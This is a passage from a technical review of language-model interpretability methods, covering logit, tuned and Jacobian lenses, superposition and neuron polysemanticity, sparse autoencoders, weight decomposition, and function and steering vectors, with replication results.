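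The experiment shows that removing certain steps changes the answer, but nobody intervened on the probe's directions to see whether the model uses them, so these weight vectors should not be counted as causally important components. Training also selects the weights that best separate the two classes. These can differ from the direction in which the model writes the signal, because some of the weights may serve to cancel unrelated variation. The unreadable lists could therefore come from the logit lens, from the way the probe learned its weights, or from a concept that has no word.

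### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the logit lens by learning an adjustment for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector b adds the missing constant. (A matrix multiplication plus a constant is called an affine map.) A starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Training then adjusts A and b, but not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities.

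Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, and with much less bias, in every model they tested. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers had made by training LLaMA 13B further. To check whether the lens relied on information that the model uses, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's predictions and removed them from the residual stream. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

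However, a lens trained to match the final output isn't trained to show the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every input, so its predictions were better on average but revealed little more about the particular text.

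The tuned lens can show a token for a vector that has no effect on the model's score for that token. Suppose two coordinates of the stream always have equal values in the lens's training text, and later layers use only the second to score "red". The lens could put all its weight on the first coordinate, all on the second, or half on each, and predict equally well on this text. It may therefore show "red" for a vector that has only the first coordinate, even though adding that vector to the stream would not change the model's score for "red". Avoiding this error requires measuring what happens when one coordinate changes and the other stays the same.

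### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a matrix of such measurements. Each entry gives the rate at which one output coordinate changes when one input coordinate changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Gurnee and colleagues compute the Jacobian from the stream at layer ℓ and position t to the final stream at position t′, which can be the same position or any later one. They then take an average:

J = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

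lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The average covers a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. It gives one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes one extra multiplication before the usual unembedding. If J were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens. Later positions count because a model often prepares a concept long before it outputs the word. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan", the model retrieves "basketball" when it reaches "Jordan", although that is unlikely to be the next word.

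The toy model with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" shows what the averaging does. Component B wrote (0, 0, 2), which projected to nothing, and acted only through a later neuron. When that neuron is active, each unit added to the third coordinate lowers the first by 3. Suppose that it is active in half of the texts used to build the lens. The average rate is then −1.5, and multiplying B's vector by J gives

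J (0, 0, 2) = (−3, 0, 2)

This gives "no" a score of 3 and "yes" a score of −3, so B now has a clear and correct reading. But if the neuron were active in only 1% of the texts, the score for "no" would be 0.06, which noise in a real model would easily hide. And if another neuron, active equally often in other texts, turned the same signal into "yes", the two effects would cancel. A component can therefore be important in particular contexts and still have no clear reading under a lens that averages over all contexts.

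The same averaging should prevent the lens from skipping ahead. Later layers turn "Mars" into "red" only when the text calls for a colour, but an activation for "Mars" can lead to the word "Mars" in many kinds of text. Averaged over a thousand varied texts, the second effect should outweigh the first.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompt. Each prompt required the model to compute a known intermediate concept that it would not write next. The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations, but large for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. On a two-step prompt, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, in layers where the Jacobian lens already gave words. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept also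 changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction for it.

A second kind of vector, called a template, represents concepts with several tokens. Each template comes from short passages, written by a language model, that lead up to a chosen word without using it. The average activation at the end of these passages is compared with the average for other words. Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Templates recovered long words about as well as short ones, while the Jacobian lens did much worse as words got longer. Like the tuned lens, templates sometimes show the answer too early.

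### How much of an activation is in words

Even the Jacobian lens gives noisy and mostly uninterpretable lists in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The excess kurtosis of the scores is close to zero there, as it would be for random vectors, and rises at around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. In an experiment that does not rely on the lens, they replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. This shows that the model settles on an interpretation at around that layer, but earlier layers could still hold content that it could put into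 words.

The lens has one vector for each token, which is more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough combination of them can reproduce almost any activation. To measure how much of an activation the lens accounts for, the researchers therefore combine only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive weights. The activations that such combinations can express make up the J-space. Every other activation has a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

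The limit of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. In the middle layers, each added lens vector improved the fit more than an added random direction did, up to about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since the single word "shark" brought up "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were visible across the middle layers at a time.

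This small share has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers made a vector for each concept by recording the model's activation when asked to tell them about it, then subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of each vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and tried to change its answer by swapping either the J-space component or the remainder for that of another concept, at equal strength. The new concept appeared among the top five outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space component, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainder. Even that smaller effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

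The comparison is somewhat circular, because a lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word. A test on two-step questions, like the one about spiders, avoids most of this problem because the model never says the intermediate concept. In this test, the J-space component held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the J-space coordinates were held fixed. So the remainder does influence these answers, but mostly by changing what later appears in the J-space.

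Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those that matched words the model was about to write. The model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, find an answer in a passage and choose among multiple-choice answers almost as well as before. Accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the band was widest. Performance on translation, summaries and analogies fell below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps contained information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

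They describe the tasks that survived the ablation as automatic and the others as flexible, but it is not obvious in advance which tasks belong to which group. Multiple-choice questions about facts survived, while TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the fact itself, did not. A task might also survive because the ablation missed some of the words it depends on. The reviewer expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an imperfect direction removes only part of a concept.

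### Replications

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared space, and that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens for reading it. The reviewer is more cautious about individual readings, expecting the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there, and recommends using it more to find hypotheses than to confirm them.

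The reviewer repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using only 25 texts to build the lens. They replicated the results on translation and misspelled words, and the reviewer also counts the experiment on associations as a success. Swapping a concept that the model had chosen to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. The experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the experimenters made a mistake or because the model is less capable.

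The result on two-step facts is harder to interpret. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Swapping "France" for another country might change the answer only because the vector for "France" resembles the one for "Paris". The experiment would then not show that the model identifies the country first. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects the facts were too easy and too closely related, but the Qwen experiment does not by itself show an intermediate step.

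In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at ranking the token the model was about to predict. It did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2-small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2-medium. Building the lens from 150 texts instead of 30 made no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical rank it gave that token in the early layers about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

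These losses are less damaging than they look, because the test rewards predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues report that their Jacobian lens is also the worst of the three at this in Claude, which they attribute to its showing intermediate steps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. A second result counts more heavily against the Jacobian lens. Because it averages over later positions, it should be good at predicting words that come a little later, but in GPT-2-small it typically gave the next five tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. The test did not cover unspoken intermediate concepts or swaps, so whether GPT-2 has anything like a J-space remains open. Still, the results show that researchers working on a small model should not assume the newer lens is better.

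### Work that leaves no words

A model can also use information when no word for it appears in the lens's output. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage about past events and asked it to predict the next word. Its prediction fit the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens at any position. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear, at positions where the text was identical.

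To look for the missing information, they trained a probe for tense and removed its J-space component. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, even though "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Instructing the model to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense moved "past" up the list but hardly changed the probe's reading. The model therefore represents a sentence's tense at least partly separately from the label "past".

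A second experiment is more convincing because it intervenes on the model. Claude can continue a passage whose lines all break at about the same width, which requires it to count the characters in each line. The lens showed no numbers while it did this. When the researchers swapped the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks did not move. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently represents the count in two ways, and the one that sets the line breaks does not depend on the words for numbers.

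Conversely, a readable word may have no part in the task. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" both when the model was naming the language and when it was continuing the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its example of an author who wrote in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

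Some of what lies outside the J-space probably corresponds to words that the lens cannot produce. Another method, which trains a second model to describe activations in short phrases, explained only 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10%, because the method first rescales the activations so that weak directions count as much as strong ones.

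Much of the rest seems to have a function that people can describe but that the model doesn't need to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. After they set aside directions that simply trigger a particular next word, at most about 15% of the directions had sharply peaked token scores under the Jacobian lens. One peaked direction had an excess kurtosis of 20.9 and gave high scores to "limit" in several languages. Another had an excess kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to the text that activated it. That text still made its role fairly clear, because the direction became active on the loop variable in code that counts down.

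A researcher who finds a component with a meaningless logit lens projection should first try a better lens, which may well give a readable result. If the projection is still meaningless, the researcher should next examine the text that activates the component and the parts of the model that use its output. The researcher can test the explanation about loop variables this way on new code, by checking whether the direction activates when a loop counts down but not when it counts up.

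## Components that mix many meanings

Some components project to a jumble of tokens because they write several things to the residual stream at once. Each part might have an obvious theme if a researcher projected it alone, but the list for the whole component shows only a few tokens from each part, or none. For years, much of the field thought this mixing was normal for neurons, but several studies from late 2026 argue that it is rare.

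### Polysemanticity and superposition

A component is polysemantic if it responds to or promotes several unrelated concepts, as when a neuron activates on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The word only describes what an observer sees, and observers can disagree about which concepts are unrelated.

Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemanticity. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. (A feature is any property that the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French.) Suppose a network has to store three features in two coordinates, and gives them these directions:

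- French: (1, 0)
- legal: (−1/2, √3/2)
- rude: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If a text is French but neither legal nor rude, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, leaving only the reading for "French". If the text is both French and legal, the activation is (1/2, √3/2), and both features are read at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions add up to zero, and so do all three readings. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

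The first coordinate changes with all three features, so it is polysemantic, and no other choice of axes could give each feature its own coordinate. But polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, so a polysemantic component doesn't prove that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. If a network stores just two features, along the perpendicular directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each coordinate still changes with both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own coordinate.

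### How a sum of readable directions becomes unreadable

An idealised case shows how much mixing it takes to make a projection meaningless. Suppose a component writes a vector v of length one, which is an equal mix of k concepts with perpendicular directions:

v = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k) / √k

Suppose also that each concept has some tokens of its own, whose rows in the unembedding have a cosine of 0.3 with the concept's direction. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) These rows then have a cosine of 0.3/√k with the mix.

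These tokens are ranked against the rest of the vocabulary. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of a random direction with v averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Among 128,000 random tokens, the highest cosine will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, or about 0.07. (These are roughly the dimensions and vocabulary size of Llama-3.1-8B.) The cosine of the concepts' tokens with v, 0.3/√k, falls to this level near k = 19.

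| Concepts in the mix | Cosine of each concept's tokens with v | Cosine of each concept's direction with v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 19 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The last column shows why such a component can still be causally important. If a later neuron's input weights point along one of the concepts, their cosine with the component is 0.23 at k = 19, almost 15 standard deviations above what a random direction would give. Even when the component mixes 100 concepts, this cosine is higher than the best chance match among the tokens.

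As a component mixes more concepts, its list of top tokens loses any recognizable theme well before the tokens become noise. Geva and colleagues' annotators needed at least four of the top 30 tokens to mark a pattern. If eight or more equally strong concepts share those 30 places, each gets fewer than four on average. With about 8 to 19 concepts, every token may still reflect one of them, but a reader will see no pattern in the list.

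The figure of 19 depends on the assumptions. If the concepts have unequal shares, any concept that makes up more than about 5% of v's squared length stays visible, however many others share the rest. Related concepts that share tokens would reinforce each other, so more of them could be mixed before they became unreadable. But a cosine of 0.3 may be too high for concepts that have no good single token. Real token vectors also differ in length and form clusters, so chance matches can be stronger than random directions suggest.

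### Separating the mix

If a neuron's weights are a mix of this kind, it might be possible to separate them again. Avrahamy and colleagues, whose use of kurtosis came up earlier, built a method called ROTATE for this purpose. It needs only the model's weights and no text. For a neuron's weight vector w, it works as follows:

1. Search for a vector v, of the same length as w, that minimises −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine(v, w). The first term rewards a few tokens with extreme scores, and the rest penalises moving away from the neuron's actual weights. The constant λ sets the balance between them.
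2. Find the tokens whose scores under v are many standard deviations from the average, and ignore them from then on.
3. Start again from w, so that the search has to find a different direction.

After 50 rounds, the method has produced 50 directions, which Avrahamy and colleagues call vocabulary channels. The masking in step 2 is essential because without it, nearly every round found the same direction again, and 20 rounds together accounted for only 19% of the length of the neuron's weights, compared with 78% with masking. They also had to exclude "glitch" tokens from the start. These tokens rarely appeared in training, and their unusually long or short vectors would otherwise pull the search toward them.

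The test of ROTATE covered 100 random neurons from each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel using its top 50 tokens and the texts that matched it best, then wrote new texts that fitted the description and others that did not. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of directions from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% of random channels.

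Avrahamy and colleagues then removed single channels from the neuron's weights. Removing the channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing a different channel hardly changed it. They also had the model put the neuron's output vector into words by inserting it into a prompt for repetition. Removing a channel made its top tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the resulting text, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent, though this increase varied widely between neurons.

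The result for activations follows partly from arithmetic. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product, and removing a channel subtracts an amount proportional to that dot product, so the texts assigned to a channel must lose more than others when it is removed. The test with newly written texts is better evidence because it does not have this problem.

Two simpler methods did no better than chance on Gemma. One repeatedly took the top tokens from the neuron's own list and masked them, and the other was FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals. The first method's failure fits the idealised case, in which reading further down the list only gives more tokens from every concept, in no particular order.

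### Can a search for words show that there are none?

ROTATE searches for directions with peaked token scores, so it will tend to find them whether or not the model uses them. Under the same assumptions as before, turning a random vector with no concepts in it 18 degrees towards a single token's direction leaves its cosine with the original at 0.95, a penalty of 0.05. The token's score rises to 20 standard deviations above the average, which raises the excess kurtosis from zero to about 1.25. Even with λ at 0.1, the lowest value that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the reward is 0.08, so the peaked vector would score higher than the random one. If the vocabulary contains closely related tokens, their scores will rise too, giving the list of top tokens a theme.

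They also ran the search from four random starting points on 50 neurons and found largely the same channels each time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matching pairs. This shows that the search is stable, but not that the channels are real, because the token directions closest to a random vector would also be the same each time. A useful control is to run the search on random vectors of the same length and check whether the neurons' channels are more peaked and have more predictive descriptions than those found in the random vectors.

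The search can't prove the opposite either. Depending on the layer, 29% to 54% of channels failed the test with new texts. Some of these channels may have been poorly described and others may have been artefacts, or the neuron may respond to something that tokens express badly, such as the character count that sets Claude's line breaks. If ROTATE finds nothing convincing in a component, this rules out one kind of content, and the component may have no word content to separate.

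### What activates a feature and what it does

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, separate mixed activations without requiring that the parts correspond to tokens. The middle layer of such a network has many more units than the activation h has dimensions, and training allows only a few of them to be active at a time:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b)
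h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the f values. Researchers call each unit a feature. Its row of W_enc determines which activations turn it on, and its direction d is what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers use so many units because of superposition. If the model has packed more features into h than h has dimensions, a dictionary with only one direction per dimension could not include them all. The largest dictionary Anthropic trained for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and the researchers thought the full set was orders of magnitude larger.

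Researchers usually name these features by having a language model read texts that activate the feature and write a description, which is scored on how well it predicts the feature's activation on other texts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that this procedure does not test how the feature affects the output of the model that contains it. They count a feature as representing a concept only if it is active when the concept is in the input and manipulating it changes the part that the concept plays in the output.

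A feature can meet one condition and not the other, because one set of weights determines what activates it and another determines what it adds. A feature with an obvious trigger may have little effect because later layers do not use it or because other features carry the same information. Another feature may activate on texts that have nothing in common except the word that comes next. The first kind looks meaningful in a list of texts and the second in a list of tokens, so a researcher who checks only one list will misjudge some features. Even with both lists, unrelated tokens do not imply a weak effect, as the toy model's component B showed.

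Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's steering experiments with open autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic effect, but it depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and they had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart. A label based on what triggers a feature is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature does, and researchers still have to intervene on the feature to test it.

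### The case for cleaner neurons

The difference between triggers and effects also matters for ordinary neurons, because a neuron that looks polysemantic by its triggers can have a single effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

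This neuron's projection is also easy to misread. Activations in a gated layer can be negative, and this neuron only has an effect when its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector. A researcher who projects the output vector and reads the top of the list will see the tokens that the neuron suppresses.

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of well-chosen neurons steer a model about as well as vectors trained for steering, so the interpretations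 have some practical use.

This does not fit easily with ROTATE's 50 channels per neuron. But Avrahamy and colleagues chose to run 50 rounds, so the number is not a count of the neuron's meanings, and many of the channels may be variations on one theme. ROTATE also decomposes the weights of randomly chosen neurons, including parts that may rarely matter, while Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons add in particular cases.

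*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenges the older view more broadly, though it presents its claim as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. Roughly 90% of these cases had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

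Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to weak tools and to faults in older networks. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that was the source of many early claims about polysemanticity. After architectural changes that are now standard, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to neurons that come to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so the texts that activate it look unrelated to someone who doesn't know its history.

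The 90% figure depends, as Cammarata acknowledges, on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. Weak activations tend to involve looser associations, such as general stories of sea voyages for a neuron about the Titanic. A sceptic could also object that a chain of associations like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" is easy to construct afterwards for almost any set of texts. A description that predicts something new would answer this objection.

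The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations that the other model had guessed from the description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage. Most neurons had a single function, or one that far outweighed the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

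They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in this model's experts raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far this generalises by allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token. Within each family of conventional models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original experiment had left untouched one expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model from that experiment kept about 18% of its active neurons.

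This criticism concerns how many neurons a model uses, and does not show that individual neurons are hard to read. But it matters for larger components. A layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so even if each neuron promotes one clear concept, the sum can easily mix too many concepts for any to stand out. Attention outputs and trained directions can mix concepts in the same way. The neuron studies make superposition a less likely explanation for a single neuron's meaningless projection, but they do not change the calculation about sums.

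### Taking the weights apart

Another approach divides the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W x ≈ U₁(V₁ · x) + U₂(V₂ · x) + …

Each subcomponent measures how far its input x points along V and outputs U scaled by that amount. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent superposition if it exists. The subcomponents and a leftover term add up to the original weights. Because the subcomponents are pieces of the network itself, an explanation based on them does not rely on a second model that imitates the first.

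Many different sums give the same matrix, so training favours those in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. A separate network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token position. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or in part, should then leave the output unchanged. If two subcomponents wrongly judged unneeded add 5 and −5 to the same score, removing both would not reveal the mistake, but removing only one would change the score. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train against an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination.

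Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The subcomponents were about as interpretable as the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation, and the method split one feature into several near-copies less often than transcoders did. In the attention layers, some subcomponents with a recognisable function spanned several heads, so a single head may be hard to interpret because it contains only part of the mechanism. To test their understanding, they edited the weights by hand and changed the model's emoticon predictions as intended. The model is tiny by current standards, so it is not yet clear whether the method works as well on a large one.

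The decomposition also bears on the dispute over neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), a co-author of the decomposition paper, notes that the decomposition found fewer active subcomponents in the neuron layers than there are neurons, whereas more would be expected if those layers stored many more features than they have neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in every part of a network would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression than the neurons do. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons even though the stream they write to is full of overlapping directions. A researcher who cannot read a direction in the stream would then have good reason to look at the individual neurons that write to it and read from it.

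## Vectors that set a task without naming its answer

A component's projection can also be unreadable because the component carries an operation, such as "give the opposite of this word", instead of a concept. An operation has no particular answer until the model applies it to a word, so the projection may not favour any token. Function vectors are the best-studied candidates for such components.

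### Extracting a function vector

Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a model will usually write "dirty", although the prompt never names the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate a task t. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which hides the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts:

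effect of a head = P(right answer, with the head set to its average) − P(right answer)

In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects across tasks. The function vector is the sum of what these heads write on average, and they added it to the residual stream h at the last token of a new prompt:

v_t = sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on task t
h′ = h + v_t

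Adding the vector about a third of the way through GPT-J raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both tests used only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J never produced the word's opposite without the vector, but did so 61% of the time with it.

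*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead ranks heads by how far their output on task prompts differs from their expected output on ordinary text, so the heads can be chosen without a patching search.

### What the top tokens leave out

Most of these vectors had readable projections. The top tokens for the country-to-capital task were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and those for the plural task were plural nouns. The antonym vector projected to words that suggest reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate". Only the translation vectors projected mostly to nonsense.

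Todd and colleagues then tested whether the top tokens were enough to set the task. They optimised a new vector until its projection matched the original's top 100 tokens, and added it in place of the original. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, and on capital cities from 83.2% to 58.1%. Matching all 50,000 tokens instead gave 39.6% on antonyms but only 29% on capitals.

A complete list of token scores determines the vector almost exactly, apart from its length and anything else the rescaling step removes, because the unembedding has many more rows than the residual stream has dimensions. The missing information is therefore in the scores, but it is spread over thousands of small ones that nobody looks at.

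The top words in a task vector's vocabulary projection may be a by-product of the examples used to build it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified model that stores inputs and outputs in separate halves of its state. A vector built from examples then contains a blend of their answers in the output half, which the last layer reads out. On this account, "Moscow" and "Paris" appear because the example answers were capitals.

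The vector's effect on the output depends on the question. Adding the capital-city vector to a prompt about South Africa multiplied the probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by about 110, and that of "London" by less than 4. When the question was about Syria, the probability of "Damascus" rose most. Boosting a fixed list of tokens could not have produced both results.

Antonyms also show that later layers must compute part of the answer. If the model found opposites just by adding a fixed vector v to its representation of a word, then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, so 2v = 0 and v would have no effect. Yet one function vector works in both directions. A role for later layers also fits the finding that function vectors lose nearly all their effect when added in roughly the last third of the network, where a direct boost to the right tokens should still work.

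### Steering without decoding

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =". The vectors came from the whole residual stream at the last token instead of selected heads:

v = average h with five examples in the prompt − average h without examples
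h′ = h + αv

Nadaf tried steering strengths α from 0.5 to 5 at every layer. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to prompts without examples or steering, to check whether the first token of the right answer was among the top ten at any layer. A case (one task on one model) counted as steerable if steering accuracy exceeded 10%, and as decodable if logit lens accuracy exceeded the same threshold.

Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens revealed the answer but steering failed. Only three of the 72 cases fit that description. Both methods worked in 58 cases, neither worked in one, and in ten steering worked although the lens did not reveal the answer. The most striking of the ten was the capital-city task on the base Llama model, where steering reached an accuracy of 0.880 and the lens only 0.056.

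The paper concludes that the vector does not project to answers, and that nothing in the model's state reveals the answer even when steering succeeds. These two conclusions need separate evidence.

### The vector's own projection

There is fairly good evidence that a vector can set a task even when its own top tokens rarely include the answer. Vectors for past tense, plurals and Spanish translation steered with over 90% accuracy, but the top tokens of the past-tense vector included "deo", "aber" and "aday". Depending on the model, an average of 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens matched any correct answer for its task. The vector for giving a word's first letter was a partial exception, because about 82% of its top tokens in the base Llama model were single characters, though not the correct letters for particular words.

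This measure is strict because a past-tense verb outside the task's list of 90 would not count as a match. The vectors also often worked best in early layers, where the logit lens is unreliable.

A vector's vocabulary projection also depends on how the vector is extracted. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares several directions for steering Qwen3-8B towards code that handles dates. The standard difference of averages, which Nadaf also uses, projected to "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The paper's own method gave "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime".

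Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the whole activation at the last token of a prompt with examples into a prompt without them. This preserved 80–90% of the accuracy the model had with examples. Some of these activations projected to words that name the task, such as "capital". One for translating French into English projected to "English", but also to "Mason", "immer" and "Santi".

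The logit lens shows few answers in Nadaf's vectors, but this is not true of every vector that sets a task.

### Is the answer in the model's state?

The figure of 0.056 for capital cities comes from prompts without steering. The base Llama model named the capital on only 8% of these prompts, and at the last layer the lens gives the model's next-token prediction. The low figure therefore mostly shows that the unsteered model was unlikely to name the capital.

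Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found the same dependence in Gemma-2-2B. At its best layer, the lens ranked the right token first for 47–95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, depending on the task, but for at most 17% of those the model got wrong.

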